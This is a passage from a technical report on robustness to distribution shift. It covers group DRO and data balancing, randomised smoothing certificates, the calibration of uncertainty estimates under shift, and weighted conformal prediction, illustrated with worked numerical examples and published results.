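| Setting | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| One pass through the data | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

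Group DRO works best here with strong regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. With the usual settings, the network memorises every training image, including the 56 rare ones, so the loss is close to zero in all groups and group DRO has almost nothing to correct. When Sagawa and colleagues made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger, the network could no longer fit every image. Accuracy on the worst group's training images was then 35.7% with ordinary training and 97.5% with group DRO.

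Without strong regularisation, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, but group DRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as similar under this condition, which fits the CelebA result but not the Waterbirds one.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 and 0.03 for the group of 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

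### Balancing the groups instead

A much simpler method is to discard images until all groups are the same size, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, 56 in each of the four groups. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared this method with group DRO on four datasets, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method. They also tested balanced sampling, which keeps all the data but draws equally often from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

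| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA: blond hair | CivilComments: toxic comments | MultiNLI: contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 |
| Discarding images or texts | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 68.9 |
| Balanced sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 69.9 | 78.0 |

Discarding data did about as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets, and each pass through the remaining data took about an eighth of the time. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error? (2022)* proves that discarding data can reduce worst-group error in a simple linear classifier when extreme examples are fairly common. A large group has more extreme examples than a small one, so they can push the classifier's boundary into the small group.

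The exception is MultiNLI, where the model predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing does too much harm here because only about 7% of sentences contain these words. The amount of discarded data can't be the whole explanation, since balancing keeps similar shares of MultiNLI (about 4%) and Waterbirds (5%).

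Ordinary training reached 85.5% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' best run, probably because Youbi Idrissi and colleagues searched more settings. They chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, so even ordinary training benefited from group labels. When they chose by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer who can label only a few examples by group should therefore label the validation set first. This may be harder in practice than on Waterbirds, whose validation set has equal numbers of each type of bird on land and water, because a random sample would contain few of the rare cases.

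### Voting under noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for each individual image. A classifier f labels many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g outputs the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the image to change g's answer. With two classes, if f gives the winning label with probability p, no change with an ℓ₂ size below

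R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For a 90% vote it is 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A 99% vote gives 1.16, and a tie gives zero.

The proof is based on the classifier that is easiest to attack among all those with a 90% vote. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the near side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.64. The attacker must move the image that far to tie the vote. Every other classifier with the same vote is at least as hard to attack in that direction, so the guarantee holds for any f, however large or complicated.

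Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies and used a cautious lower limit, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. If 90% of the copies get the same label, the certified radius is about 0.55 with 1,000 copies and about 0.63 with 100,000. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The system gives no answer when the vote is too close, so an attacker can prevent an answer by making the vote close without changing the winner.

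Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from the small chance of a wrong certificate. Cohen and colleagues' best certified accuracies on ImageNet were 49% at r = 0.5, 37% at r = 1 and 12% at r = 3. Larger radii require more noise, and raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced clean accuracy from 67% to 44%.

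Most of the progress since 2019 has come from using a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to clean the noisy copies before classifying them. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 71% at r = 0.5. The cleaning also causes a covariate shift, because the diffusion model estimates the noise imperfectly and the classifier receives images slightly unlike those it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift (2025)* describes adversarial training against this shift and claims new records on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. Certified accuracy still trades off against clean accuracy. In a test on 250 images in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing (2025)*, taking five votes on each noisy copy instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

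Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that smoothing can also certify accuracy when the whole distribution shifts. Cohen and colleagues mention a result that gives a simple version of this guarantee. Moving an image by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most d/σ, so the probability p changes by at most about 0.4 d/σ. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of noisy images when σ = 0.5. If the images in use differ from the originals by 0.1 on average and keep their labels, it will be right on at least 80 − 8 = 72% of their noisy versions. Some images may move much further than 0.1, provided others move less.

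### How large should the set be?

All these guarantees depend on the chosen set, and natural shifts can fall outside it. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 values. Brightening each value by a tenth of its range would leave the object easy for people to recognise, but it is an ℓ₂ change of about 39, while the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' results above is 3. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that certify regions of other shapes, but someone still has to choose the shape. Group DRO has a similar limit, because no mixture of the four Waterbirds groups contains a bird in a desert.

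Making the set larger can make the model too cautious. Mehrabi and colleagues derive the worst-case squared error of a linear model under a Wasserstein limit of ε (with p = 2):

( root-mean-square error + ε‖θ‖₂ )²

Suppose model A has an error of 1.0 and weights of size 2, while model B has an error of 1.2 and weights of size 1. With ε = 0.1, their worst-case squared errors are 1.44 and 1.69, so DRO selects A. With ε = 0.5, they are 4.00 and 2.89, so it selects B. If the data then hardly change, the developer has accepted a 44% higher squared error (1.44 instead of 1.00) for unnecessary protection. Sagawa and colleagues likewise warn that large general sets lead to overly pessimistic models trained for implausible distributions.

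The right size depends on the distance to Q, which nobody knows before the model is in use. Even then, unlabelled data can show how far the inputs have moved but not whether the right answers have changed, as in the fever clinic.

Sinha and colleagues' bound partly answers this objection because it holds for every ρ at once. A developer can see how quickly the guaranteed loss grows with distance without choosing one value of ρ, though training still requires a choice of γ. Defining the set by groups requires no distance, and the groups don't have to be exactly right. In CelebA, blond men are rare, so sex is a spurious cue for hair colour. Sagawa and colleagues withheld the label for sex and used lipstick instead, along with four irrelevant features such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training under the same strong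 penalty.

For attacks, choosing the size of the set takes less guesswork, because a threat model already specifies what the attacker may change. A smoothing certificate holds against every attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented. The seven ICLR defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated had no such guarantee. For natural shift, experiments on Waterbirds and similar data favour finding examples of the rare groups over protecting the model against everything within some distance.

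## Does a model's stated confidence stay accurate under shift?

Uncertainty estimation lets people check a model's low-confidence predictions, but after a shift it works only if the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

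If a picture gets logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The highest probability, 67%, is the model's confidence. The probabilities add up to 100% even if the picture shows a lorry, because the formula has no option for "none of these".

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Large networks tend to be overconfident. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence towards 100%, whatever its accuracy on new data.

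To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort N predictions into bins by confidence. They then average the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions nₛ:

ECE = Σₛ (nₛ / N) · |accuracyₛ − confidenceₛ|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 20 points. If it also makes 300 predictions with 60% confidence and gets 180 right, the second bin has no gap, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is (100/400) × 20 = 5 points. The ECE is small even though all of the error is in the most confident predictions, which people are least likely to check. It also depends on how researchers draw the bins, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out.

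### Why calibration alone can mislead

In the fever clinic from the start of this report, 40 of every 100 patients have a fever, 20 of those 40 are ill, and no one else is ill. Model A gives every patient a 20% chance of being ill, while model B gives patients with a fever 50% and everyone else 0%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but model A can't help a doctor decide whom to treat. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* about any model that always predicts the overall frequency of each outcome.

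Proper scoring rules avoid this problem by giving the best expected score to a model that reports the true probabilities. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, and model B scores 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.10. Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. If the true probability is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.25.

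The Brier score splits into parts that show where a model falls short:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on how common the illness is (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 here). Resolution rises the better a model separates patients with different risks, and is 0 for model A and 0.06 for model B. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, and is 0 for both.

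Even a proper score may not match what a user needs. A doctor who considers a missed illness nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment should treat anyone whose risk is above 10%. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Brier score averages the harm from such decisions equally over all thresholds from 0% to 100%. The logarithmic loss, −ln p for the right answer, uses weights that grow without limit as the threshold approaches 0% or 100%, where one kind of mistake does almost no harm. The paper also proves that no weighting of the thresholds makes ECE rank models by the harm from their decisions. A hospital that chooses the model with the lowest ECE may therefore get worse decisions.

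### Noise and lack of knowledge

A model's prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has learned too little (epistemic uncertainty). At the fever clinic, a patient with a fever has a 50% chance of being ill, and more records of the same kind won't change that. This uncertainty is aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data contain few patients like the one being assessed, and more records of such patients would reduce it.

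A common way to separate the two is to train several models and see whether they disagree. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the answers. It is 1 bit for a 50–50 split between two answers and 0 for a certain answer. For K models whose average prediction is p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + [ H(p̄) − (1/K) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) ]

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the bracket, which measures disagreement, is the epistemic part.

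Suppose one model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, while another gives 10% and 90%. Their average is 50–50, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of disagreement. If both models give 50–50 instead, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric. More training pictures of this kind should help in the first case, but in the second the developer needs better information about each animal, such as a sharper picture.

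Researchers dispute whether this separation works in practice. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) cites Kirchhof and colleagues for the view that the two kinds of uncertainty often can't be cleanly separated and change their meaning with the context. It also cites Wimmer and colleagues on drawbacks of the formula.

Jain and Bates' experiments show that disagreement within an ensemble captures only part of the epistemic uncertainty. The networks in a typical ensemble learn from the same data and differ only in random choices, such as their initial weights, so their disagreement misses the uncertainty from the choice of sample. Jain and Bates also trained ensembles on randomly reweighted versions of the data, to imitate collecting a different sample. On four tasks, the uncertainty from the choice of sample was between 0.21 and 0.55 times the uncertainty from random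 choices in training.

The aleatoric estimate can also change when the data do. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict Californian house prices, leaving homes with extreme values of two features out of the training data and adding them to the test data. They measured uncertainty by variance instead of entropy because prices are numbers. A deep ensemble's estimate of the noise rose from 0.010 to 0.031, while its disagreement rose from 0.001 to 0.386, a much clearer signal that the data had changed. Prices of unusual homes may really be noisier, but the networks couldn't learn how noisy because they had seen no such homes in training.

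Some shifts cause no disagreement between models. At the fever clinic, every well-trained model gives a patient with a fever a 50% chance of being ill. That estimate stays correct if the extra patients are referrals, but during the outbreak the true chance is 86%, and the models all still predict 50%.

### Methods for better probabilities

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "cat" falls from 67% to 51%. The most likely answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose T using held-out data from P and then keep it fixed. If the network is overconfident by a few points on P and by 30 points on Q, they still apply the same T to both.

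Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. Developers normally disable it once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, runs each input through the network many times and averages the results. When the runs disagree, the averaged prediction has lower confidence.

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, each trained separately from a different random start. Its confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they favour different answers. In the example above, each model is 90% confident, but their average gives 50% confidence. Averaging can lower confidence and usually raises accuracy, so it narrows the gap between the two if the members are overconfident.

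A Bayesian neural network replaces a single set of weights θ with a probability distribution over all possible weights, given the training data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) approximates it by learning a bell curve for each weight and averaging predictions over weights drawn from these curves. SWAG instead fits a bell curve to snapshots of the weights from the last phase of ordinary training. To reduce computation, some versions of SVI and dropout apply the randomness only to the last layer.

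Ten networks take ten times as much storage and computation as one. Monte Carlo dropout stores only one network but still needs many passes for each prediction. BatchEnsemble is an attempt to get the benefits of an ensemble in a single pass. All members share one table of weights W in each layer, and member i multiplies the rows and columns by its own factors:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

Here ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Four separate networks need 4 million weights for that layer, while BatchEnsemble needs 1 million plus 2,000 factors for each of its four members.

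### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these methods under shift. Each ensemble had ten networks. They rotated handwritten digits or moved them sideways, and applied 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. They tested a text classifier on newsgroup topics it had not learned and on unrelated sentences. They also replaced a growing share of the categories in online advertising records with random ones.

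The table gives ECE in percentage points over the 80 corrupted versions of each image set. The upper quartile is the level that a quarter of the versions exceeded. Ovadia and colleagues couldn't get full SVI to work well on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
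| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| SVI | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Good calibration before the shift did not ensure good calibration after it. Temperature scaling worked well on the original images and under mild corruption, but its calibration error grew quickly as the corruption got stronger. On the advertising data, it raised the median ECE to 11.3 points, from 9.7 for the ordinary network.

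Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and their advantage tended to grow with the shift. Extra capacity doesn't seem to be the reason, because doubling the number of filters in an ordinary network didn't improve its calibration under medium and strong corruption. Five members gave most of the benefit, with half the computation of the ensembles in the table.

There were exceptions. SVI was the most robust method on the digits, although it had the lowest accuracy on unaltered ones, and Ovadia and colleagues warn that this ranking did not carry over to other data. On the advertising data, the ensemble had the best median Brier score, but Monte Carlo dropout had a lower ECE (8.5 points against 10.0). Dropout also had a better Brier score than the ensemble when more than 60% of the categories were random.

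No method gave reliable confidence on inputs from unknown classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained models to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA and mixed sequences from 60 other classes into the test. Even among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the best method was right less than 65% of the time. Any prediction for an unknown class is wrong, so a model can avoid these errors only by withholding its prediction.

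### Natural shifts and pretrained models

Most of the 2019 image evidence comes from artificial corruptions, and Taori and colleagues showed that results on these may not carry over to natural shifts. Two later studies tested calibration on natural shifts. Seligmann and colleagues' *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) used data from the WILDS benchmark and a version of ECE that distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues reported in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) that ensembling was more effective under shift than any single Bayesian method.

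Roschewitz and colleagues then trained 420 models on eight tasks. The shifts included new mammography scanners, X-rays from other patient populations, new wildlife-camera locations and drawings in place of photographs. Ensembles of three networks, picked at random from those they had trained, were better calibrated after the shift than single networks with every calibration method tested, so the main result of 2019 also holds for natural shifts.

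They also found that networks that started from large pretrained models, such as CLIP, were much better calibrated after a shift than networks trained from scratch. Larger size did not explain the improvement. This approach takes less computation than an ensemble, but ensembles of pretrained networks gave the best results overall.

For single networks, Roschewitz and colleagues made temperature scaling work much better by adding photographs of textures to the held-out data used to choose T. About one texture for every ten ordinary images was enough. The textures helped even with medical images, though they had nothing to do with the tasks. This is probably because no answer is right for a texture, so fitting T on these pictures favours lower confidence. Lower confidence helps when a network is overconfident after a shift, but it can be a mistake on familiar data, where calibration often got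 worse.

Changing the training itself produced the same trade-off. Label smoothing replaces a label of 100% with a slightly lower one, and entropy regularisation rewards less certain predictions. Networks trained with both had about half the calibration error of ordinary ones on two of the shifted datasets before any correction was applied. The special training gave no consistent benefit once a correction such as temperature scaling was added.

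Some earlier work cited by Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles aren't always better calibrated than their members. Averaging lowers confidence even when the members' confidence was already right, so it can make calibration worse. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration after the shift, while applying it to the average gave better calibration on familiar data for five of the eight tasks. Adding textures often made ensembles worse calibrated, perhaps because their confidence then became too low.

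### Rankings from small datasets

All these comparisons used thousands of training examples or more. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rankings hold with 30 to 500 examples. They trained six methods on five datasets with numerical answers, drawing 50 random training sets of each size, and compared the results using a proper scoring rule. The table gives the estimated probability that Monte Carlo dropout scores better on average than a deep ensemble.

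| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the building data, dropout was almost certainly better with 50 examples and almost certainly worse with 200. On the concrete data, 200 examples were too few to tell whether dropout was better or worse. A difference in averages may also be too small to matter to someone with a single dataset. With 50 synthetic examples, dropout's average advantage was about as large as the variation between training sets, and Zhan and colleagues estimate that a new experiment would reproduce the ranking only 72% of the time.

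They didn't test under shift, so their results don't contradict the finding that ensembles hold up better when the data change. But a clinic with records of 100 patients can't assume the best method for 50,000 photographs is also best for its own data.

### Can one network imitate an ensemble?

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), using the CIFAR-10 test images both in their original form and under the strongest corruptions. The table gives accuracy in per cent and ECE in points.

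| Method | Accuracy, original | ECE, original | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1 | 3.4 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6 | 2.1 | 57.8 | 25.1 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8 | 3.2 | 54.7 | 30.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2 | 0.7 | 57.5 | 20.6 |

BatchEnsemble did hardly any better than the single network. On corrupted images, a standard measure of disagreement between its members was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for the deep ensemble. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members had almost identical weights and gave almost identical answers. Because the members agreed so closely, they had little chance to correct one another's mistakes or lower one another's confidence.

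Zamyatin and colleagues acknowledge that BatchEnsemble's inventors got better results with larger networks and much longer training. The type of data may matter too. Blørstad and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble on tables and time series, and found that it matched deep ensembles, including under shift, with far fewer weights. They suggest that image networks make it hard for the ensemble's members to become different, because these networks already reuse the same weights across the whole picture. They admit that this doesn't explain the failure on digits, where Zamyatin and colleagues used a network that doesn't reuse weights this way.

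The house-price data also give a real example of calibration scores being misleading. When Blørstad and colleagues added the unusual homes, the single network's typical error rose from about 0.1 to 0.54 on their scale, while that of both kinds of ensemble rose from 0.097 to 0.18. Yet the single network had the best calibration scores, so choosing a model by those scores alone would have meant choosing one with three times the ensembles' error.

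### After a strong shift

Under the strongest CIFAR-10 corruptions, the deep ensemble had the lowest calibration error of the four methods and almost the same accuracy as Monte Carlo dropout. But its accuracy was only 57.5%, and its calibration error was 20.6 percentage points, about 30 times as high as on the original images. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 78%, which implies about 22 errors per 100 predictions when the actual rate was more than 42.

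With labels from the new data, a developer can measure the gap between confidence and accuracy and correct it. Suppose a model's accuracy on predictions with 90% confidence has fallen to 70%. In a sample of 100 such predictions, the share of right answers will usually lie between 61% and 79%, which is enough to detect the problem, although the sample would be too small to detect a gap of three points. For a choice between two answers, dividing the model's logits by a temperature of about 2.6 lowers 90% confidence to 70%. The same temperature would make the model underconfident on its original data, and it wouldn't correct any wrong answers.

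## Can error rates be guaranteed after the data change?

Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on how often its answers will be wrong, which none of the uncertainty methods described so far does, even on familiar data. It outputs a set of answers instead of one, and the developer decides in advance how often the set may miss the right answer. The share of sets that contain the right answer is called coverage. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, credit the idea to Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, who developed it in the 1990s. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but the standard version requires new data to come from the same source as the old.

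### Split conformal prediction

The most common version starts with a finished model.

1. Hold out n labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. Give each example a score that is high when the model does badly on it. For a classifier this can be 1 minus the probability of the right label, and for a numerical prediction it can be the size of the error.
3. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores. The threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), counting from the smallest and rounding up.
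4. For a new input, compute the score that each possible label would have if it were the right one. Output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 held-out scores and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. If this score is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. The picture that got 67% for "cat", 24% for "dog" and 9% for "fox" would get the set {cat, dog}.

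The guarantee requires the 99 held-out examples and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition. The new example's score, computed with its true label, is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. If it ranks 90th or lower, at most 89 held-out scores are below it, so it can't exceed the 90th smallest of them and the set contains the true label. The probability of this is 90/100. (Ties can only raise it.)

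The argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so a poor model gets the same coverage as a good one but needs larger sets. The number of held-out examples also matters. With only eight, the rule requires the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every label.

### What the average hides

The 90% coverage is an average over inputs and over the possible choices of held-out data, so it doesn't apply to any one case or group. The coverage of a particular threshold depends on which data were held out. With 99 held-out examples, it will be between about 87% and 93% roughly two times in three.

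Differences between groups can be much larger. Suppose a camera takes 80% of its photographs by day and 20% at night, and the prediction sets always contain the right answer by day but only half the time at night. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, as guaranteed, but someone who uses the camera only at night gets 50%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a smaller gap on synthetic data with five classes. Three methods had about 90% coverage overall but 73% to 79% on the hard cases, even though their sets for those cases averaged between three and four of the five labels.

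A developer who knows the groups can compute a separate threshold for each. This guarantees 90% coverage in every group, provided the examples within each group are exchangeable, but each threshold is based on fewer scores. If 19 of the 99 held-out photographs were taken at night, the night threshold is the 18th smallest of their 19 scores.

### Reweighting the held-out examples

Suppose the owner moves the camera to a place where it takes 60% of its photographs at night. Coverage falls to 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%, only because the mix of day and night photographs has changed. The proof no longer applies because the new photograph is more likely than the old ones to have a high score.

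Tibshirani and colleagues repair this by applying the usual covariate-shift weights, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), to the held-out scores. For a new input x, the share of the total weight that goes to held-out example i is

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / ( w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x) )

The new example also has a weight, w(x), but its true score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares of the total weight, added up from the smallest score, reach 90%.

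In the camera example, w is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for day and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for night. If 80 of the held-out photographs were taken by day and 19 at night, and the new one was taken at night, the weights add up to 80 × 0.5 + 19 × 3 + 3 = 100, so each night photograph carries 3% of the total. Suppose the highest scores all come from night photographs. The new photograph and the two highest held-out scores together carry 9% of the weight, and adding the third highest would make 12%, so the threshold is the third highest score instead of the tenth highest, as it was without weights. The higher threshold makes the sets larger and brings coverage back to at least 90% on the new mix of photographs.

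Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils (wing sections) in NASA experiments. They simulated a shift by resampling the test data so that low frequencies, among other things, became more common. Without weighting, average coverage over 5,000 trials fell from 90.2% to 82.2%. The intervals stayed the same length, so the drop could not be detected from their length. Weighting with the true ratios raised coverage to 90.8%.

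Weighting made the results vary more from trial to trial, because a few heavily weighted examples determine the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, weighted examples are as informative as (Σw)² / Σw² equally weighted ones. For the 99 photographs this gives 97² / 191 ≈ 49, so the shift has in effect halved the developer's held-out data.

In practice nobody knows the true ratios. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires no labels. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, that input's weight is p/(1 − p). With equal numbers of old and new photographs, a night photograph has a 75% probability of being new, which gives the correct weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3. On the aerofoil data, two kinds of classifier both gave 91.0% coverage.

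The main objection is that this is much harder with complicated inputs. The aerofoil data have five features, while an X-ray has many thousands of pixels, and a flexible classifier may find some irrelevant detail that identifies every new scan. The probability p is then 1 and the weight is infinite. Even with five features, one of the two classifiers gave a probability of 1 in about 2% of cases, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 99%. That classifier's intervals were still sometimes much longer than the other's.

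If the inputs changed only because some simpler variable changed, the developer needs only the ratio for that variable. For example, a model that predicts life expectancy from genetic data may be used on a population with a different mix of ancestries. If ancestry affects life expectancy only through the measured genes, and people of the same ancestry have the same distribution of genes in both populations, the developer can estimate the ratio for ancestry instead of for thousands of genes. But this works only if the developer correctly identifies the cause of the shift.

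The weights also require the shift to be a covariate shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) attributes a version for label shift to Podkopaev and Ramdas, but, as at the fever clinic, unlabelled records aren't enough to determine which version to use.

### Limiting the loss without knowing the shift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, make no assumption about the kind of shift. They prove a limit on how much coverage it can cost. The developer gives each held-out example a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, according to how far it can be trusted to resemble the new data. If the examples are independent,

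lost coverage ≤ 2 Σ wᵢ d(Pᵢ, Q) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the distribution that example i came from, and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

If all 99 examples have a weight of 1 and a distance of 0.02 from the new data, coverage falls by at most 2 × 99 × 0.02 / 100 ≈ 4 points, to no less than 86%. As the distance grows, the limit quickly becomes too loose to be useful. In the camera example, the probability of a night photograph rises from 20% to 60%, a distance of 0.4, so the limit is 79 points and the guaranteed coverage is only 11%, while the true figure is 70%. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares the distributions of the scores instead of the whole examples, so changes that don't affect the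 model's errors don't count. In practice, nobody knows the distances for either version, so a developer can't use the formula to certify a model.

It is mainly useful for choosing weights. When data drift over time, recent examples should be closer to the new ones, so Barber and colleagues multiply an example's weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. If the distribution changed suddenly k steps ago and has been stable since, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300. If the data haven't shifted at all, the weights do not reduce coverage.

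Faster decay reduces the influence of old data sooner but leaves fewer examples to set the threshold. With a 90% target and a decay factor below 0.9, the new example's share of the weight is always above 10%. Because its score counts as infinite, the interval is also infinite, so it always covers the true value but is useless. Barber and colleagues leave the best choice of weights as an open question.

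### Results on real shifts

Barber and colleagues tested these weights on electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. They predicted the transfers from prices and demand. As a control, they shuffled the records to remove the drift. The table gives average coverage, with a target of 90%, and average interval width.

| Method | Shuffled: coverage (%) | Shuffled: width | Real order: coverage (%) | Real order: width |
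|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | 89.9 | 0.639 | 85.2 | 0.565 |
| Recent data weighted in the threshold | 90.8 | 0.652 | 89.0 | 0.606 |
| Recent data weighted in the threshold and the model | 90.8 | 0.663 | 89.3 | 0.527 |

The standard method's coverage averaged 85.2%, but it was lower for a long stretch in the middle, when the transfers were harder to predict. Weighting the threshold recovered most of the lost coverage but made the intervals 7% wider. Weighting the model as well gave the narrowest intervals and the best coverage, because a model fitted mainly to recent data made smaller errors.

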